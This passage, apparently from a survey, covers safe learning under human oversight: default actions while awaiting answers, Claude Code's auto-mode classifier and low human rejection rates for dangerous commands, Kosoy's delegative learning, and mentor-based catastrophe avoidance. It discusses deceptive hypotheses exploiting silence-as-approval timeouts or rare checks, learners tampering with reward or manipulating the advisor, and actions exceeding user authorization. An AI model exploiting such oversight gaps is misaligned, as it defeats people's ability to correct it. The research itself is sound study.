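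The model also assumes that an epiphany is permanent, but real people may come to doubt their earlier answers. Huang and colleagues suggest that showing someone a screenful of similar cases, without asking for labels, might bring on the epiphany sooner. For example, the manager could look through a month of credit notes in one sitting instead of seeing them one at a time.

### What to do in the meantime

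While it waits, the learner has to do something, even if that is nothing.

| While waiting, the learner can | This is safe only if |
|---|---|
| Take a default action that the designer checked in advance | The default is safe whenever a query could arise, and stays safe until the answer comes |
| Take a cautious action that every plausible hypothesis accepts | Such an action exists, and the true hypothesis is plausible |
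| Hand over control | The human is ready and takes over in time |
| Save up queries and send them in batches | The decisions can wait |
| Act on the answer it predicts | The prediction is right |

The natural default for invoices is to hold the payment. The car might slow down in its lane, which is reasonable on an empty road but dangerous in front of a lorry. Testing the default under average conditions isn't enough, since a deceptive hypothesis can trigger it when it is most dangerous. The designer should also check what happens if every copy of the program takes the default on the same day. A timeout that treats silence as approval is the worst default, because a deceptive hypothesis only has to disagree when nobody is there to answer.

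To find a shared cautious action, the learner needs hypotheses about which actions are acceptable, not just which one the human would choose. If overtaking and keeping a distance are acceptable under one hypothesis, and braking and keeping a distance are acceptable under another, the car can keep its distance while it asks. If the true hypothesis is in the plausible set, the shared action is acceptable under it too, but continuing that action must also be acceptable for as long as the wait lasts. If no action is acceptable under all the hypotheses, the learner still needs a default.

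Handing control to the driver doesn't remove the delay. If she needs ten seconds to take over at 108 km/h, the car has to start the handover 300 metres before the danger and drive safely until she is ready. She also needs enough practice to drive well after that.

Batching works well with holding disputed invoices. After each answer, the program can drop any question in the batch that would no longer help it choose between its hypotheses. Urgent questions still need one of the other options.

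A learner can avoid the wait by acting on the answer it predicts the human would give. In Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, Christiano describes a system that does this for every decision and consults a human on perhaps one in 100,000, chosen at random. Her answer can come long afterwards, so she can spend hours on a decision that the machine made in seconds, and one person can oversee many machines. This could work well with an honest predictor, but it gives no protection against a deceptive hypothesis that needs to succeed only once, because even if the system consults her about the fatal decision, she answers after it has acted.

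Some deployed AI agents combine several of these options. Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has an "auto mode" in which a separate AI classifier approves or blocks risky actions in place of the user. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, a blocked agent looks for a safer way to do the task instead of waiting. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops and asks the human. If it is running where it can't ask anyone, the process ends. The designer has to check this default action too, because an agent that stops halfway through moving a database could leave it unusable.

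### How people answer requests from AI agents

Claude Code also provides some of the best evidence on how carefully people answer when a program asks often. Without auto mode, it asks the user before running commands or changing files. Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so a high approval rate isn't bad in itself.

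A controlled experiment tested whether people were paying attention to permission requests. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Only 143, or 13.6%, rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

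On dangerous commands, the error rate was 86%, rising to about 95%. A hypothesis that differed from the truth only on such commands would gain weight from nearly every answer. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have cared less than a real user would. Anthropic was also arguing for its own alternative to these requests. Still, 13.6% is very far from what a safe learner needs.

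If the invoice program asked all 2,079 of its worst-case questions in one sitting, the manager would answer 2,029 of them after already answering at least 50. If the program holds disputed invoices, 99 questions remain. These could be spread over several days, although the experiment didn't test whether a break restores attention.

People can also respond to frequent requests by turning them off, and then any guarantee that relies on asking no longer holds. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

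Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. This may mean people look harder at fewer, larger decisions, which would favour batching requests. But people can also reject a plan because they want a different feature, so the higher rate isn't evidence that they catch dangerous plans.

The auto mode classifier answers without waiting for a human, and it blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so adding their review would have helped little. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorized, the classifier missed 17%. It often detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A learner that took its answers from such a classifier would avoid most of the delay, but it would learn the classifier's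 judgment instead of the human's.

These figures measure how carefully people answer, not how quickly. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to, so a question could wait until he next checks. A designer has to measure the delay in a trial, separately for each kind of question and time of day. The average delay is enough to estimate the number of queries, but the default action has to stay safe for the longest delay.

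## Setting conditions on a human whose answers are carried out

Once the office manager answers a query, the program does what she says. If she wrongly approves a transfer that empties the company's account, no later answer can bring the money back. Most of the guarantees so far concern the hypothesis weights, and keeping the true hypothesis plausible doesn't help a company that is already bankrupt. Some theories therefore set conditions on the actions the human takes. They differ in how skilled she must be and in whether the learner can end up doing better than she does.

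### Learning which actions are safe

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) starts from a problem that no learner can solve alone. In one environment, a learner gets a reward of 1 on every step as long as it takes action a, but if it ever takes action b, it gets 0 forever, a state Kosoy calls a trap. In another environment, a and b are swapped. A learner that doesn't know which environment it is in can only guess, and it can't recover from a wrong guess. Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that there are no traps, or that the learner starts afresh after each episode.

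Kosoy adds a human advisor. On each step the learner either acts or delegates the choice of action to the advisor. Her action takes effect as if the learner had taken it, and the learner sees the action, the resulting state and the reward. There are finitely many states, and what happens next depends only on the current state and action.

Each of the N hypotheses describes both how the environment responds and how the advisor acts. One of them is true, and under each of them the advisor must be "ε-sane":

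- She never takes an action that loses long-term value.
- In every state, she takes an optimal action with probability greater than ε.

Suppose the program orders stock each month from one of three suppliers. Supplier A is cheap, supplier B is expensive, and supplier C is a fraud that will empty the company's account. A manager who never uses C and tosses a coin between A and B is sane for any ε below one half.

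The learner works in episodes of T steps:

1. At the start of an episode, draw one hypothesis at random, in proportion to the posterior weights.
2. On each step, look up the best action under that hypothesis.
3. If every remaining hypothesis says that the advisor might take this action here, take it. Otherwise delegate.
4. Update the weights on what happened, and permanently discard any hypothesis whose weight has fallen below a threshold η. (In this section, η is Kosoy's threshold and not the queried error rate.)

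Since a sane advisor never enters a trap, any action she might take must be safe. The learner only needs to know that she could take it, not that she probably would. Once the learner has seen her order from both A and B, it can choose between them by price, and it soon orders only from A.

The number of delegations is limited because each one gives the learner information. Typically, the learner delegates when the advisor takes the proposed action with probability above ε under the hypothesis the learner drew, but never takes it under some other hypothesis. Both hypotheses have a weight of at least η, so watching her reduces the learner's uncertainty by an amount of order ηε on average. The uncertainty starts at ln N, so the expected number of delegations is at most of order ln N/(ηε) when ε is small.

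### What the regret bound promises

Kosoy measures regret against the best possible policy for the true environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. Future rewards count for less by a factor of γ per step, so the learner plans about H = 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead. Averaged over the N hypotheses, its regret is at most

$$C\left(N\eta+\frac{\bar t}{T}+\sqrt{\frac{T\ln N}{H\eta}}+\left(|A|+\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)\frac{T\ln N}{H\eta^2}\right).$$

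Here C is an unspecified constant, |A| is the number of actions, and t̄ measures how many steps' worth of reward the learner can lose to a recoverable error. The first term covers the risk of discarding the true hypothesis. It has the same form as α/w in Theorem 2 of Cohen and colleagues, since w is 1/N when the prior weights are equal. The other terms cover recoverable errors, time spent following wrong hypotheses, and delegations.

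With the best choice of η and T, the regret bound shrinks in proportion to 1/H^(1/4), while the number of delegations grows in proportion to H^(1/4). Planning 10,000 times further ahead cuts the regret bound to a tenth and allows ten times as many delegations. But with 100 hypotheses, three actions, ε = 0.1, t̄ = 1 and C = 1, the bound on the average regret falls below 1 only if the learner plans more than about 40 million steps ahead. Kosoy's bound, which applies to each hypothesis separately, falls below 1 only if the learner plans more than about 10¹⁴ steps ahead.

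A learner that delegated every order would be perfectly safe but would earn no more than the manager, who wastes money on B half the time. Kosoy's learner needs the manager only to show which actions are safe. It then learns from the rewards which of those actions is best.

A single mistake by the manager can defeat this scheme. Suppose the company has two accounts, and the manager accidentally orders from C once, which empties the first. Every hypothesis in which C is a trap assigned that order a probability of zero, so its weight drops to zero. C is safe under the remaining hypotheses, so the program may now use the second account to order from C by itself.

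### Stronger and weaker advisors

Kosoy has published several versions of this theory. In the earliest, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner can't see the rewards, so it has to infer what is valuable from the advisor's choices. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor* then made the rewards visible and relaxed the conditions on the advisor's choices. A third version deals with catastrophes that are already approaching.

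| Version | What the advisor must do | What the learner can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse | Take the best action most often, and enter traps with a probability that falls very fast as the planning horizon grows | Nearly optimal reward without seeing rewards, even in very general environments |
| Merely sane | Never lose long-term value, and take an optimal action with probability above ε | Nearly optimal reward when there are finitely many states and rewards are visible |
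| Catastrophe mitigation | Be sane once the danger is over, and nearly always avoid adding to it before then | Removal of a danger that she couldn't remove alone |

In the inverse version, the program can't see the prices, so the manager can't just toss a coin between A and B. She has to choose A more often than B. Kosoy's conditions allow her only a tiny chance of choosing C. Over a horizon of t steps, the learner may delegate about t^(2/3) times, so a fixed chance of choosing C would eventually ruin the company. In a three-action example like this one, that chance has to fall faster than e^(−t^(2/3)), and the ratio of A's probability to B's has to exceed 1 by more than about t^(−1/3). Applied literally to a million steps, these rates require A to be only about 1% more likely than B, but limit the chance of choosing C to about 1 in 10^4,343.

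The merely sane advisor can choose B as often as she likes, as long as she chooses A with probability above ε, but her probability of choosing C must be exactly zero. Kosoy concedes that this condition is still unrealistic for humans and assumes an advisor who can already avoid any catastrophe.

The catastrophe-mitigation version divides states into safe, dangerous and corrupt. In a dangerous state, a catastrophe can occur on any step with a small probability δ, so doing nothing is also risky. While the danger lasts, the advisor may take any action, even an unsafe one, with probability δ on each step.

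Kosoy's example amounts to finding a code of n binary digits that ends the danger. Confirming a wrong code causes the catastrophe. The advisor types and deletes digits at random, but she almost never confirms a wrong code, and she confirms the right one with probability ε. With 30 digits and a risk of 1 in 24 million per step, she would need on the order of a billion steps to find the code, so the catastrophe would almost certainly come first. The learner has a short list of candidate codes, so it can type each one itself and delegate only the decision to confirm.

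The learner's risk tends to zero as the code gets longer, with δ and the planning horizon scaled to match, while the advisor's own risk tends to one. But the bound on the learner's risk falls only as n^(−1/4). It is still 43% for a 30-digit code, even if the hidden constant is 1.

Kosoy also suggests a way to allow small errors more generally. If the advisor loses long-term value only slowly, a learner whose behaviour stays statistically close to hers should lose it slowly too. Staying close would also limit how far the learner could improve on her. Kosoy offers the idea as a direction for future work, not as a theorem.

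### When avoiding traps is not enough

Sanity suffices when there are finitely many states, but Kosoy gives a counterexample for arbitrary environments. The counterexample is like a company that spends each month developing product A or product B, can launch only once, and earns nothing before the launch. For as many months after the launch as development took, its monthly revenue is proportional to the share of development time spent on the product that customers turn out to want.

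If development takes 100 months, one misdirected month lowers revenue by 1% for 100 months, which adds up to a loss of one month's revenue, so no single month's choice is a trap. A manager who tosses a coin each month and launches at the right time makes the best choice half the time and never makes a major error.

Her choices give the learner no evidence about which product customers want, and the environment gives none until the launch, when the learner can no longer change the outcome. Whatever the learner does, it gets at most half the possible revenue in one of the two cases. Kosoy considers also ruling out small losses that come much later, but worries that this would demand too much of the advisor.

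### Protecting the advice channel

A learner that depends on the manager's answers and on a reward signal might find a way to control either one. Kosoy calls a state corrupt if these signals are no longer reliable there, for instance because someone has sabotaged the connection, manipulated the manager or taken her place. The learner treats such a state like a trap. If the manager never takes an action that leads to corruption, any action she might take is safe in this respect too.

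*New paper* (2019), an announcement by MIRI, the research institute where Kosoy was an associate, says that under certain assumptions this kind of learner will never have its reward or advice channel tampered with, even by its advisor. It adds that the protection against traps also covers harmful changes the learner might make to itself. The finite bounds don't support "never", because there is a small probability that the learner discards the true hypothesis.

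The protection also depends entirely on the manager. If she would click a link that gives a fraudster control of her account, the learner has no reason to think the click unsafe. The assumptions require a sharp line between sound and corrupt states, and gradual persuasion may not cross one. Kosoy hopes to replace this line with a continuous measure that covers slow changes in a person's values. The inverse version goes further and requires the advisor to avoid corruption as if the worst possible behaviour would follow it. Kosoy calls this "much too strong" in general, since by then the learner may know enough to do without her.

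### Matching a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, require less skill from the mentor and offer a weaker guarantee. The mentor follows a fixed policy, which always gives the same action for the same input but doesn't have to be optimal. When the learner asks for help, the mentor's action takes effect.

On each step, an action's payoff is the probability that it avoids catastrophe, given that none has happened before. The learner never observes payoffs. Its score is the product of its payoffs, which is its chance of completing the whole run without a catastrophe. A thousand steps that are each 99.9% safe give a score of 37%. Regret is the mentor's score minus the learner's. The goal is for both the total regret and the share of steps on which the learner queries the mentor to approach zero as the number of steps, T, grows.

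To decide when to ask, the learner relies on an assumption called local generalization. Suppose it faces input x and copies what the mentor did on an earlier input x′. The assumption says that the chance of avoiding catastrophe then differs from what the mentor's own action on x would give by at most

$$L\,\lVert x-x'\rVert,$$

where L is a constant and the other factor is the distance between the inputs. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* gives the example of spots on an X-ray. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot usually carry similar risks of cancer. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, the description of the inputs has to place these two spots far apart.

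Even with this assumption, safety is impossible in general. Theorem 4.1 of Plaut and colleagues shows that if the share of steps on which the learner asks for help tends to zero, its worst-case regret tends to 1, so it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would have avoided. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections, each with its own right action, so the learner can't learn anything about one section by asking about another.

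For example, a run might have a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 queries, with L = 1 and inputs spread evenly from 0 to 1. At least 9,000 sections never get a query, and the learner can only guess there. Each wrong guess adds at most 1 in 20,000 to the risk of a step, and 1 in 40,000 on average. But the learner makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, so its chance of getting through the run is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to get through.

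The learner can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary way, without catastrophes. The algorithm is as follows:

1. Keep a weight for each policy the mentor might have, and draw one at random in proportion to the weights.
2. See which action it recommends, and find the most similar earlier input on which the mentor took that action in answer to a query.
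3. If that input is close enough, take the action. Otherwise ask.
4. On a small random share of steps, ask anyway, and lower the weight of every policy that predicted the wrong answer.

The weights limit how many mistakes the learner makes, and the distance check limits how much each mistake can add to the risk of catastrophe. Suppose a single number describes each input and there are a million steps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the theorem allows about 100 mistakes, each adding at most 1 in 10,000 to the risk. The total added risk is then at most about 1%, and the learner asks for help on about 100,000 steps.

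The method can need far more queries when inputs are more complex. With ten numbers per input, the same formula allows queries on 72% of a million steps, and this share falls to 1% only after 10⁸⁴ steps. The analysis in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* reduces these figures to 53% and 10⁴⁴ steps.

The distance check can also stop a deceptive policy. If such a policy recommends paying the €90,000 demand, the program looks for a similar invoice that the manager has paid. The nearest might be for €85,000, from a supplier she has used for years. If the program's description of each invoice includes the supplier's history, the two are far apart and the program asks for help, but if it records only the amount, they are close together and the program may pay. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* lists its reliance on perfect distances as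 a limitation and compares this to needing a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which nobody has.

### A mentor who errs once in 10,000 steps

Suppose each of the mentor's actions carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe. Her chance of getting through T steps is 0.9999^T. A learner whose regret is at most one percentage point has these guarantees:

| Steps | Mentor avoids catastrophe | Learner avoids catastrophe |
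|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90.5% | at least 89.5% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% | at least 35.8% |
| 50,000 | 0.7% | no guarantee |

At 50,000 steps, even a learner that always causes a catastrophe has a regret of only 0.7 percentage points. Plaut and colleagues note that their guarantee becomes trivial in this way when the mentor is bound to fail eventually. Theorem 5 of Cohen and colleagues has a similar weakness because it also compares the learner with the human.

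For a 99% chance of getting through 100,000 steps, the mentor's risk per step would have to be about 1 in 10 million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million tests without an error.

Kosoy's theorem doesn't cover this mentor, because she isn't sane. Still, her slips do less direct damage if she acts rarely. If they are random and the learner delegates 100 times, the chance that she causes a catastrophe is about 1%, compared with 63% if she handles 10,000 steps. The learner's own actions are still a danger, because it treats anything she might do as safe.

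### Later work

Plaut and colleagues left open whether a learner could both avoid catastrophe and do its job well when some actions are irreversible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* proves that it can. The paper compares the rewards the learner collects in the states it reaches with those the mentor would have collected in the states she would have reached. A learner that ruins the company on the first day therefore gets no credit for managing well what is left. The total regret is at most T + 1 times the regret for avoiding catastrophe, so the average per step tends to zero.

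It also compares its result with Kosoy's. Her learner can outperform its advisor, while the paper's own learner is only guaranteed to approach its mentor's performance. But the paper's learner can handle infinitely many states and doesn't have to compute posterior weights over models of the environment. The paper also says that Kosoy's regret bound grows linearly with the number of states, but the bound in her Theorem 1 depends explicitly on the number of hypotheses, not of states.

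*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) requires only that the mentors know a safe action, not that they recognize every dangerous one. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the learner believes that they could fall as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, it believes it could lose much more than it could gain by trying something new. Whenever the best value it can expect is −1 or lower, it lets a mentor choose the action. It also lets a mentor take over at random times, less and less often, so that it can learn from the results.

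Over time, this learner does at least about as well as its best mentor. It also has a safety guarantee for any event that a K-bit computer program can recognize. If L is at least 2^(K+C), where C is a constant, the learner's own choices never cause the event before a mentor has.

The mentors' errors matter here too, because the mentors act often at first. If the learner plans about ten steps ahead, the mentors act in more than 200,000 of the first million steps under the theorem's schedule. If their risk of causing a catastrophe were 1 in 10,000 per step, they would almost certainly cause one themselves.

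The required L can also be enormous, at least about 10³⁰ for an event that takes 100 bits to describe, even if C is zero. The learner can't be computed exactly, so a real system would have to approximate it. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (2026) proves, for a version with a fixed number of steps, that an approximation will make the same decision about deferring as the exact learner if the exact value is far enough from the threshold. The required distance is the planning error plus (L + 1) times a bound on the prediction error. With L = 10³⁰ and a distance of 1, the bound on the prediction error would have to be below 10⁻³⁰.

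Liaw and Plaut (2026), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, remove the mentor. Their learner either follows an existing policy, which might do unlimited harm, or abstains, which is always safe. It follows the policy only if the input is within a set distance of a familiar one on which the policy is known to work, and only if the evidence so far doesn't show that following it there is harmful. This distance is larger for longer planned runs. If the inputs are random draws from one fixed distribution, the learner's average regret tends to zero. But if every input is far from anything familiar, the learner has no safe way to learn and can only keep abstaining. Because the method relies on abstaining being safe, it suits an invoice program that can always hold a payment, but not a car that has no safe way to stop.

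### An advisor who doesn't recognize every trap

Few designers could find a human who avoids every trap. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to build an application for which no mentor is almost always safe. Kosoy replies that no learner can be expected to know what nobody knows. If an action is a trap in one possible world and necessary for success in another, and nothing distinguishes the two worlds beforehand, no method can guarantee a good result in both.

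*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* therefore also gives a guarantee relative to the advisor's own beliefs, in Corollary 1. Here the advisor doesn't know how the environment works but has beliefs about it, and acts on them almost rationally. The learner's prior treats those beliefs as calibrated, so that events to which the advisor gives a 10% chance happen 10% of the time. As the planning horizon grows, the learner's results approach the best that anyone could expect given the advisor's beliefs.

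Suppose the manager believes that a new bank has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, and that its better interest rate is worth the risk. The program moves the company's money there and the bank fails. The guarantee still holds, because it concerned only what she expected. But if one in ten of the banks she rates this way fails, her beliefs aren't calibrated and the guarantee doesn't apply.

This answers the objection that she can't know about every trap, but she still has to act on what she does know. If she hurriedly approves a transfer that she would have refused after a minute's thought, she breaks the condition whatever her beliefs are. Kosoy has proved this result only for the inverse version, with its extreme limit on slips. Kosoy expects a similar result for sane advisors, but says that proving it would be difficult in the present setting and would probably require a setting where part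 of the state is hidden.

In a discussion with Kosoy, a critic raised the further problem that a person may be sane when she does all the work herself, but not when she takes over a plan the learner has already begun. If an AI is halfway through building a nuclear reactor, an advisor who doesn't understand reactors can't tell which next step is safe.

Kosoy agreed that this kind of problem is real and proposed that the advisor keep a diary of her reasoning. The learner takes only actions that she might take, so it would have to keep the diary too. She wouldn't continue building a reactor without an explanation of how it works, so the learner wouldn't either. The critic thought this was the same as requiring the AI to be transparent. Kosoy replied that transparency would then follow from the learning method instead of needing a separate technique. The proposal would still depend on the advisor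 reading the diary carefully, but the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of the dangerous commands that Claude Code showed them.
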